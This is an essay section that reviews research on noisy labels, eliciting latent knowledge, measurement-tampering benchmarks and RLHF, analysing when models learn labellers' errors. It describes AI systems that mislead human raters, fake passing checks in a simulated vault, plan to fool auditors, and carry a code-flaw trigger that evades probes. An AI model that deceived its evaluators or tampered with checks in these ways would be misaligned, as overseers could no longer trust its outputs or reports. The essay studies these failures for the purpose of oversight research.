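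Language models now do much of the labelling that paid workers used to do, and models trained on these labels also learn the labelling models' mistakes. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) used labels from a large language model to train a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa large, to mark names and other entities in text. It then compared the two models' errors on the same test texts.

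| Kind of error by the trained model | Share that fell where the labelling model had also erred |
|---|---|
| Marked only part of an entity, or too much | 81% |
| Missed an entity | 79% |
| Marked something that was not an entity | 63% |
| Gave an entity the wrong type | 55% |

Judging by the differences between the rows, a labeller that consistently skips certain entities teaches a simple rule about what to skip, whereas wrong entity types seem to arise more often in the trained model itself. But the objection to Wentworth's calculation applies here too. Some passages are hard for any model, so without a second model trained on correct labels, nobody can tell how many of the shared errors were copied from the labeller.

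### Different sizes, the same errors

Several recent experiments compare models of different sizes on faulty labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned language models on corrupted training data for three kinds of task. Making 40 percent of the labels wrong did more damage than adding typing errors or bad grammar. The damage was greater for smaller models on two of the tasks and for larger models on the third, question answering.

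The split doesn't support either side. The experiment also measured how much accuracy the models lost, not how often they repeated the specific errors in their labels. A small model may lose accuracy because errors make the task harder to learn, while a large one may lose the same amount because it has learned the errors.

*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) comes closer to measuring copying, though it involved no training. Its researchers put an example and its label in a model's prompt and asked for the label of that same example, so the model could succeed by copying. When they replaced the label with a random one, models from the more capable families usually copied it less reliably, and so did the larger models within most families. The paper's explanation is that a larger model's own expectations about the answer compete more strongly with the label in the prompt. This supports Simplicia,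 since the more capable models were generally harder to mislead. But a random label usually conflicts with the expectations of a model that understands the example, while a human mistake that appeared thousands of times in its pretraining data may match them.

Larger models do not always avoid learning a labeller's systematic errors. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025), classifiers trained on a language model's labels plateaued at a lower level of performance than better labels allowed, and even a 7-billion-parameter model did not close the gap. The paper attributes the plateau to systematic errors in the labels. The classifiers did especially badly on rare kinds of example, but the drop in performance was negligible on a simple set of film reviews.

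Together with the weak-supervisor experiments, these results make it hard to defend a general rule that more capable models copy more labelling errors. The effect of model size seems to depend on whether the errors conflict with what the model has already learned or match something it can readily predict. Artificial errors mostly test the first case. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites NoiseBench, a benchmark on which real errors by experts, crowds and language models were considerably harder to overcome than simulated ones. Its own experiments swapped labels between classes that models often confuse, which is a step towards realism. But they did not measure how well the trained model fitted the corrupted labels, so they do not show whether the model had memorised them.

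### Models trained to err for Bob

Experimenters can also teach a model both the truth and a specific mistake, then look for each inside it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The training labels were correct when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, but followed a plausible but wrong rule when the name was "Bob". For example, Bob's rules counted a city as northern if it lay east of Greenwich, and a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

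The 96 resulting models mostly learned to give each character's answers. The theory of unlimited labels predicts this, because the name makes Bob's errors completely predictable. A few of Bob's rules were hard to teach. When Bob identified a book's author by first name alone, for example, the models hardly learned to separate his answers from Alice's.

The researchers then trained probes on the models' internal activity. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes trained on correct labels scored 0.862 on Bob's prompts and 0.867 on Alice's. The models therefore still represented the truth almost as clearly when giving Bob's wrong answers as they did on Alice's prompts.

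In a harder test, probes were trained on only Alice's easiest questions and then tested on Bob's hardest. On those hard questions, a probe that followed Bob's labels scored 0.53, and one that followed the truth for Alice scored 0.87. The best kind of probe scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. Probes did better on more capable base models, and also when fine-tuning had changed only a small part of the network's weights.

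Both sides can cite these results. The models' answers followed the faulty labels wherever a cue made the errors predictable, as Wentworth would expect. But learning the errors did not destroy the models' knowledge of the truth, and probes recovered that knowledge more easily from larger, more capable models. This comparison doesn't show whether larger models followed Bob's rule more or less closely.

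This is also an easy case because Alice's half of the training data rewarded each model for keeping track of the truth, and the name indicated when to use it. In the guarded vault, no label records a hidden theft, so training would not reward the reporter for keeping track of one.

### Tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built a small version of the vault in code. The vault is a list that initially contains an object called Diamond. Two pieces of code, one for a protector and one for a robber, act on the list. Three checks then measure how shiny the shiniest item is, how hard the hardest item is, and whether the printed list includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rewrites the shininess and printed-list checks to give the expected answers, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally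 hard rock. All three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

The training data had 5,000 trusted examples, in which the checks were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 percent of the untrusted examples, all three checks were positive even though the diamond was missing. The task was to tell these fakes from real successes without seeing the true answer for any untrusted example.

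Roger and colleagues first trained models to predict the results of the checks, including the faked ones. On the diamond data they tried three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. The score, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, rose from 0.87 with 70 million parameters to 0.89 with 160 million, and to more than 0.9 with 410 million. The larger models, trained on the same faulty labels, predicted those labels better. But the score covers every kind of example, and most examples involved no faking, so some of the improvement must come from understanding the code.

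A 350-million-parameter model pretrained on more code predicted the checks at least as well as the largest Pythia model. It was also much better at separating real diamonds from fakes when the researchers trained it on the truth. Greater capability therefore helped the model learn either rule, and the labels determined which one its answers followed.

The researchers also tested training only on cases where the truth and the measurements agree. They used a dataset of stories in which an AI has to earn a certain profit and sometimes plans to fool the auditor instead. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters to predict what the auditor would find, then fitted a probe on simple, trusted stories that contained no deception. On the other stories, the probe scored below 0.5, meaning it tended to rank faked successes above real ones. A probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect,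 so the model contained the information.

That result resembles CoinRun, where correct rewards also left the intended goal undetermined. It is weaker evidence about auditors, because no company or auditor existed and GPT-4 supplied both the "truth" about the profit and the auditor's findings. Results also varied between datasets. On the diamond data, several methods told real successes from fakes better than simple fine-tuning did, but on a set of faulty computer programs no method improved much on the simplest ones. The models there were poor at predicting even the test results, so they may not have contained the information the methods were meant to extract.

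### Policies that find the raters' mistakes

In the best-known example of a policy exploiting its raters, researchers in 2017 trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by showing people short clips of its behaviour and rewarding the behaviour they preferred. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* reports that the robot instead learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made the hand's position easier to judge.

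Wentworth cites this as a case of a system learning its raters' errors. Davis answers that the robot learned by trial and error from nothing, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of human knowledge and stays close to its starting point. Both points are fair. The robot surely had no model of what people believe, so a policy can exploit a rater's errors without simulating the rater. One of the movements the robot tried happened to look right, and the reward then made that movement more common.

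Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the language models that Davis had in mind. They applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training against a reward model, to two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs.

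For question answering, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. This imitated their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The raters' verdicts agreed more closely with this reward than with true correctness.

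After training, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements. The researchers knew the right answers from readers who had no time limit and from full sets of program tests.

| Task and reward | Change in how often raters approved | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
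|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar evaluations | Up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot users | Up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | Up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate, but the raters approved of them more. The last column compares only cases the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of easy and hard questions cannot explain the rise. With the first reward, the raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers, and they wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the tests raters were likely to try.

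This supports the point that matters most to Wentworth, because ordinary training produced the effect in pretrained language models with no instruction to deceive, and the raters did not notice. It also supports what he said about bribes, because the models succeeded by making wrong answers look right. The short time limits probably made the effect larger, and the programming reward imitated careless marking. But the reward based on chatbot users' preferences was widely accepted, and careful marking is expensive everywhere.

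Wen and colleagues used a single model size for each task and measured the models only before and after training, so their experiment doesn't show that larger policies mislead people more. Davis cited Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding, from experiments with a "gold" reward model, that the size of the policy made little difference to how badly it over-optimised. That is evidence against the problem getting steadily worse with size, but those policies were exploiting the flaws of a small reward model, and a larger policy might have more of an advantage over people.

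Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe of the model's internal activity. The same kind of probe had scored 99.3 percent on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a trigger, but it did no better than chance on the models that had learned to mislead through ordinary training. A probe's success on deliberately planted errors, such as Bob's, may therefore be weak evidence that it can detect errors that a policy learns without anyone planting them.

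## Extra evidence that separates the concept from the labeller

The researchers in these experiments could tell a copied mistake from a correct answer because they knew the truth from another source. Someone who has only the labels cannot do this, no matter how many labels they have.

### Why labels alone cannot separate them

Suppose the labels are numbers, and write each one as g(x) = f(x) + e(x), where f(x) is the correct answer and e(x) is the labeller's error. Take any function h, add it to the correct answer and subtract it from the error:

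g(x) = [f(x) + h(x)] + [e(x) − h(x)].

The labels stay the same, so they fit a world whose correct answers are f + h just as well as they fit the real one. If h equals e, the labeller in that world never makes a mistake. In the vault, a "yes" on every screen clip fits both the concept "the diamond is in the room" with a labeller who gets screens wrong and the concept "the camera shows a diamond" with a labeller who is always right.

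Probabilities have the same problem. If a labeller records "yes" for 70 percent of a group of similar clips, the diamond may be safe in 70 percent of them and the labeller always right, or it may be safe in all of them and the labeller wrong 30 percent of the time. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) gives the general rule that someone who knows the labeller's error rates can work out the probabilities of the correct labels, but if both are unknown, many combinations produce the same labels.

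Li and Cai call this point elementary and show that the missing information can reverse a practical decision. In their example, each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. One supervisor labels every input 2u + z + v, and the other labels it −2u + z − v. The student has features for u and z but none for v, so it learns 2u + z from the first supervisor and −2u + z from the second. The correct answer is u/2 + v in world A and the opposite, −u/2 − v, in world B.

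| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Squared error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Squared error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Squared error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 when blending the labels | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The inputs, the labels and the trained students are identical in the two worlds. In world A, a developer should use supervisor 1's answers directly, because a student trained on them gives worse answers. In world B, the student is the better choice. Any procedure without access to correct answers will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of the worlds. An even blend of the two supervisors is the safest option, with a squared error 0.25 above the best possible in either world.

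Comparing the supervisors' labels does not help. Subtracting one set from the other removes both the correct answer and any error the supervisors share, leaving only the difference between their errors.

### Values and mistakes

The same problem arises when a machine tries to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

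Any reward function can fit any behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give three simple descriptions that fit a person perfectly. The person may value nothing and happen to act this way, may be fully rational and value doing exactly what they do, or may be perfectly perverse and hate everything they do. Watching the person in more situations does not rule out any of these.

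Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out either. Every description that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing the signs in both the values and the planner takes only a few extra bits, so a sensible account of a person is about as simple as one in which the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

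Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the three odd ones, because it would have to specify details such as how far an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something, an effect that seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs assume that length is measured in a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that gave the sensible account a one-character name.

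People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation, which they call normative assumptions. Labelling usually relies on a similar assumption, that the labeller is trying to report the truth. This is reasonable, but it doesn't identify where the labeller fails. We can also open the vault to check whether the diamond is there, but we have no such direct check for a person's values.

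### Several labellers

In 1979, the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate labellers' error rates without knowing any correct answers. Their model assumes that each case has a hidden true class and that each labeller has some probability of recording each label for each true class. It also assumes that, among cases with the same true class, labellers make mistakes independently of one another. An algorithm then alternates between estimating the true classes from the error rates and estimating the error rates from the true classes.

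Suppose three people judge the same clips, and each is equally likely to err in either direction. Count "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and let r = 2a − 1 for a person who is right with probability a. Multiplying two people's labels for a clip cancels the true answer, because it appears in both labels and its square is 1, so the average product is r₁r₂.

If the three pairs agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of clips, their average products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

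r₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64,

so r₁ is 0.8 and the first person is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 and 70 percent for the others. With only the first two people, the single product of 0.48 would fit accuracies of 90 and 80 percent, but also 98 and 75 percent.

If labellers can err more often in one direction than the other, a task with three labellers and two classes has seven unknowns: the share of safe clips and two error rates for each labeller. The frequencies of the eight possible combinations of labels supply seven independent numbers. With two labellers, there would be five unknowns and only three independent numbers. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, warn that having at least as many numbers as unknowns is not always enough to determine the unknowns. In one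 model with three classes and four yes-or-no labels, 15 numbers fail to determine 14 unknowns.

Allman and colleagues build on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. With two classes and three labellers, the theorem guarantees a unique solution, apart from swapping the class names, if both classes occur and each labeller's answers depend at least partly on the true class. In the example, the labels also fit a world in which every true answer is reversed and the three people are right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time. Ruling that out requires assuming that the labellers are mostly right, which is a mild version of the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable.

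Error rates may also differ from one input to the next. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, proved that three independent noisy labels per input are then necessary and sufficient to determine the error rates. This result draws on Kruskal's theorem, which still requires both answers to be possible for a given input. If a clip determines whether the diamond is there, repeated labels for that clip show only how often people say "yes" to it.

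### Errors that every labeller shares

The independence assumption fails in the vault. Suppose three people watch the same footage, and each misreports what it shows on 5 percent of clips, independently of the others. On the 2 percent of clips with a screen, the footage shows a diamond that is not there. The labels are independent given what the footage shows, so the Dawid and Skene model fits perfectly with "the camera shows a diamond" as the hidden class. It estimates that each person errs 5 percent of the time, but each is wrong about whether the diamond is there 6.8 percent of the time.

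Among the clips where the diamond is gone, nearly all the labellers say "yes" to those with a screen and "no" to the others, so their labels are strongly correlated. A method that chooses the class within which labels are independent will therefore reject "the diamond is in the room" in favour of the proxy. Adding labellers who watch the same footage makes this wrong conclusion more certain.

Developers now often use panels of language models as judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 examples, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then k judges are worth about

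k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the examples, and its best single member on 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with an expected 0.02 percent if their errors were independent. The Dawid and Skene method scored 70.7 percent, slightly worse than a simple majority vote. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. The three most similar pairs of models came from different companies.

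*SynthAVE* (2026) found much the same in judgements about online products, where 21 set-ups of language-model judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors were more correlated within a family of models (0.53) than between families (0.34). The panel still outperformed each of its members, so correlated judges can be useful, but their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

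Kohli also estimated that people's errors are less correlated, so that ten people are worth about four to six independent votes. This comparison favours people because the answers treated as correct came from the same pool of annotators, so an error that most of the 100 people shared would count as correct.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement, as psychologists treat a questionnaire. In their simplest model, a label reflects

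true value + difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + passing noise.

Repeated labels from the same person show how much their labelling varies from one occasion to the next, and comparisons between people show how their tendencies differ. An item's true value and its difficulty are harder to separate, because both are the same for every annotator. As in the original shift argument, adding a number to one and subtracting it from the other leaves every label unchanged.

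Chew and colleagues applied their approach to 500 pairs of sentences from the same kind of task that Kohli used. Four people had labelled each pair and explained their choices, and two months later they judged all the labels and explanations again. When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times higher for ambiguous items. Some of this effect follows from the definition, because the researchers had identified the ambiguous items partly from the pattern of annotations. Errors depended more on the item than on the annotator.

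They then counted a label as an error only if the annotator who gave it later rejected it. Differences between annotators now accounted for nearly all the structured variation, and ambiguous items had slightly fewer errors than others. This suggests many departures from the consensus reflected careful readings of an unclear sentence. For such items there may be no single c*(x), and a developer has to decide whose reading to teach before asking whether the labels teach it. To test whether there is a single correct answer, Chew and colleagues propose checking where the disagreement comes from. If it comes mostly from a few confusing items, a single answer is plausible, but stable disagreement between particular people suggests they are applying different concepts. The test cannot reveal an error that all annotators share and continue to endorse.

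### Clean labels

Clean labels, which people know to be correct, add information about the truth itself. In Li and Cai's example, one clean label is enough to tell world A from world B, because the correct answers in the two worlds have opposite signs for every input. Real problems allow more than two possibilities, and the number of clean labels needed depends on the question.

Suppose a developer wants to know only whether a student improves on its supervisor. If the difference in their squared errors is γ, the noise in the clean labels has variance σ², and the developer accepts a probability δ of a wrong answer, the number needed grows in proportion to

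(σ²/γ²) · log(1/δ).

Halving the difference quadruples the number of clean labels needed. Asking the question about many supervisors takes no more labels if the supervisors are near-copies of one another. In Li and Cai's simulations, as the number of questions rose from 2 to 256, the number of clean labels needed to judge every supervisor reliably stayed at about 100 when the questions were identical, but rose from 175 to 749 when they were unrelated.

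If we use n clean labels to choose the best blend of m supervisors, the expected loss from choosing imperfectly is about σ²d/n, where d is the number of differences between the students that the other evidence leaves unresolved. This number is at most m − 1 however many features the student has, so blending five supervisors requires estimating at most four numbers. Knowing how the developers trained the supervisors can reduce d further. With three or more supervisors, an assumption like Dawid and Skene's can also reduce it, leaving only the supervisors' common scale unknown.

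These savings come from using the clean labels only to choose the best blend of the available supervisors. If all the supervisors are wrong about screens, the best blend is probably wrong about screens too.

Rare cases can also greatly increase the number of clean labels needed. If 2 percent of clips have a screen and people check clips at random, 100 clean labels will miss the screens 13 percent of the time. It takes about 230 labels to have a 99 percent chance of including at least one screen. For a trick that appears in one clip in a million, it takes about 4.6 million. Li and Cai prove that this problem can persist even when every average that describes the supervisors' labels stays the same, so checking those averages would not reveal it. Clean labels are most useful on the plans that the vault's planner would choose, because its search can make rare tricks common among them.

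An AI can do most of the judging, with a small checked sample used to correct its biases. But Kohli, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of clean labels needed by more than half. This limit matters most for the strongest models, because nobody has a more capable judge for them.

### Modelling what the labeller saw and believed

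Sometimes developers know why a labeller errs. If they know what the labeller could see and what the labeller concluded from it, they can treat the label as a judgement about the situation as the labeller understood it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this idea for reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person compares two records of an AI's work, o and o′, without seeing everything the AI did. Let G list the true value of each possible course of events, and let B list the probability that the person gives to each course of events after seeing each record. The person's estimate of a record's value is then the average (BG)(o), and the person prefers o to o′ with probability

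σ( β[ (BG)(o) − (BG)(o′) ] ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and β measures how consistently the person chooses the record that seems better.

Standard training assumes that the person saw everything, so it rewards work that looks good. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting policy is worse than one trained on the true values, it either makes people overestimate its work more than they would overestimate the best policy's work, or gives up real value to stop people underestimating its work.

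If developers know B, unlimited comparisons tell them BG, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices. They can recover G itself unless some change to the values disappears when the person averages over what might have happened. In symbols, the remaining ambiguity is

ker B ∩ im Γ.

Here ker B contains every change that averages to zero for every record, and im Γ contains every pattern of values that summing rewards over the states along the way can produce. If they share only zero, the feedback determines the values.

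Two examples about installing software show both outcomes. In the first, an AI can add a command that hides error messages. A successful installation leaves the same record with or without that command, so the feedback determines only an average of the value of hiding errors and the value of not hiding them. If the person thinks both equally likely, an average of 1 could come from values of 1 and 1, or from 101 for hiding errors and −99 for not hiding them. An AI that learned the second pair would hide errors whenever it could.

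In the second example, a successful installation leaves no message, so the person can't tell success from not trying. The AI can prove that it succeeded by producing a long log, but the person would rather not read one. Here, the assumption that values are sums of rewards for individual states removes the ambiguity about what the person values, because any change to those values that left the feedback the same would violate the assumption.

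Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated person, using two settings of the person's beliefs for each. Standard training led to the wrong action in all four cases, while training with the correct belief model led to the right action in three. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback was still ambiguous. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. This is encouraging, but a real person doesn't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer.

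*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes the labeller more realistically, as someone who thinks in terms of a few features, believes each is present to some degree, and adds up their values. Suppose the features that matter in code include whether it is valid and whether it has a security flaw, and a reviewer gives one valid program a score of 3 without noticing its flaw. If the reviewer never notices a flaw in any program, the scores contain no information about the value of a flaw, and are consistent even with a reward for adding flaws.

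If the reviewer does notice a flaw in another valid program and gives it −7, a flaw must be worth −10, because the first score shows that validity is worth 3. Developers who know that the reviewer missed the flaw in the first program can then work out that its score should be −7, even though the mistaken score remains in the data. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity always disappears if adding and subtracting the combinations of features that people believe they see can produce every combination that can really occur.

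The same method would solve the vault problem if the developers knew which features were really present in each case, including whether the diamond was gone. The labeller says "no" to visible thefts and believes the camera, so when they say "yes" to a screen clip, they are approving of a diamond they think is there. The theory assumes that the developers know the true features. In the vault, only the predictor's internal calculations contain that information, and the direct translator is meant to extract it.

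Lang and Forré suggest that developers could relax the assumption by using a broader model that can represent everything in the true belief model, even if they don't know which of its parts correspond to the person's concepts. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the broader model, the values inferred with it are right. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, in the hope that human concepts are simple combinations of its features. A broader model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it generally needs more varied feedback. Lang and Forré have not tested the proposal on a real system.

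### Labels from people who know more

Another way to get better labels is to ask someone who knows what the original labeller could not see. Christiano and colleagues' report on the vault considers three versions of this idea. Each would defeat the reporter that made the previous one fail.

#### The operator who stages the tampering

A trusted operator could run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer contradicts the operator's label, while a direct translator matches it.

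This would remove the problem of the screen in front of the camera if an operator thought of using one, because it adds the cases that were missing from the support, with correct labels. But the operator can stage only tricks that people can think of. A reporter that reasoned with human concepts more thoroughly than any observer, checking for all hundred weaknesses, would therefore match the operator's labels as well as the translator does. It would still miss an attack that depended on physics unknown to people, such as corrupting a computer's memory by operating its transistors under conditions that look harmless.

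#### Labels made with AI assistance

AI assistants could help people learn the missing physics. Researchers have proposed training such assistants on tasks that people can break down into parts small enough to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works and that the assistants are honest. With their help, the operator could stage attacks that no unaided person would understand, and a reporter limited to people's original concepts would fail on them.

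Their objection is that the assistants may need too much computing to match the predictor. The predictor was trained by gradient descent, which keeps any change that improves its predictions, whether or not anyone can explain it. The assistants have to reach the same knowledge through steps that people can follow. A network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computing to train than one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If developers can use only slightly more computing than the predictor needed, the assistants may never catch up. A reporter that bases its answers on the best human-understandable picture of the world would then fit all the labels and still miss an attack that only the predictor can detect.

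This counterexample depends on the cost limit, which Christiano and colleagues impose because they want a method that developers could use without falling far behind competitors who ignore the problem. A developer willing to pay much more for honest answers could go further with AI assistance.

#### Adopting a better model of the world

The last proposal, imitative generalization, would use the efficiency of gradient descent to improve people's own understanding. A computer would search through possible changes to a person's picture of the world, predict how well the person would forecast events after each change, and keep the best change. The operator would adopt the improved picture and use it to stage attacks and label the results. This is even more speculative than using AI assistants.

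If it worked, people might understand everything the predictor does, but the picture of the world that predicts best might not include diamonds or robbers. A person who adopted that picture could forecast every detail of the footage without knowing how to answer the question about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues compare this to being given the program that simulates our universe and a way to watch it. With enough study, people might find the part of the program that corresponds to a diamond, and the match might be obvious once they saw it. But nobody has described how to recognise the right match for an arbitrary model, and a naive search could find a human simulator again.

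This counterexample, like those to the penalties on the reporter, comes with no estimate of how likely it is. If the predictor represents objects such as diamonds, better-informed labellers could help a lot, though their labels would still cover only what they have learned to see.
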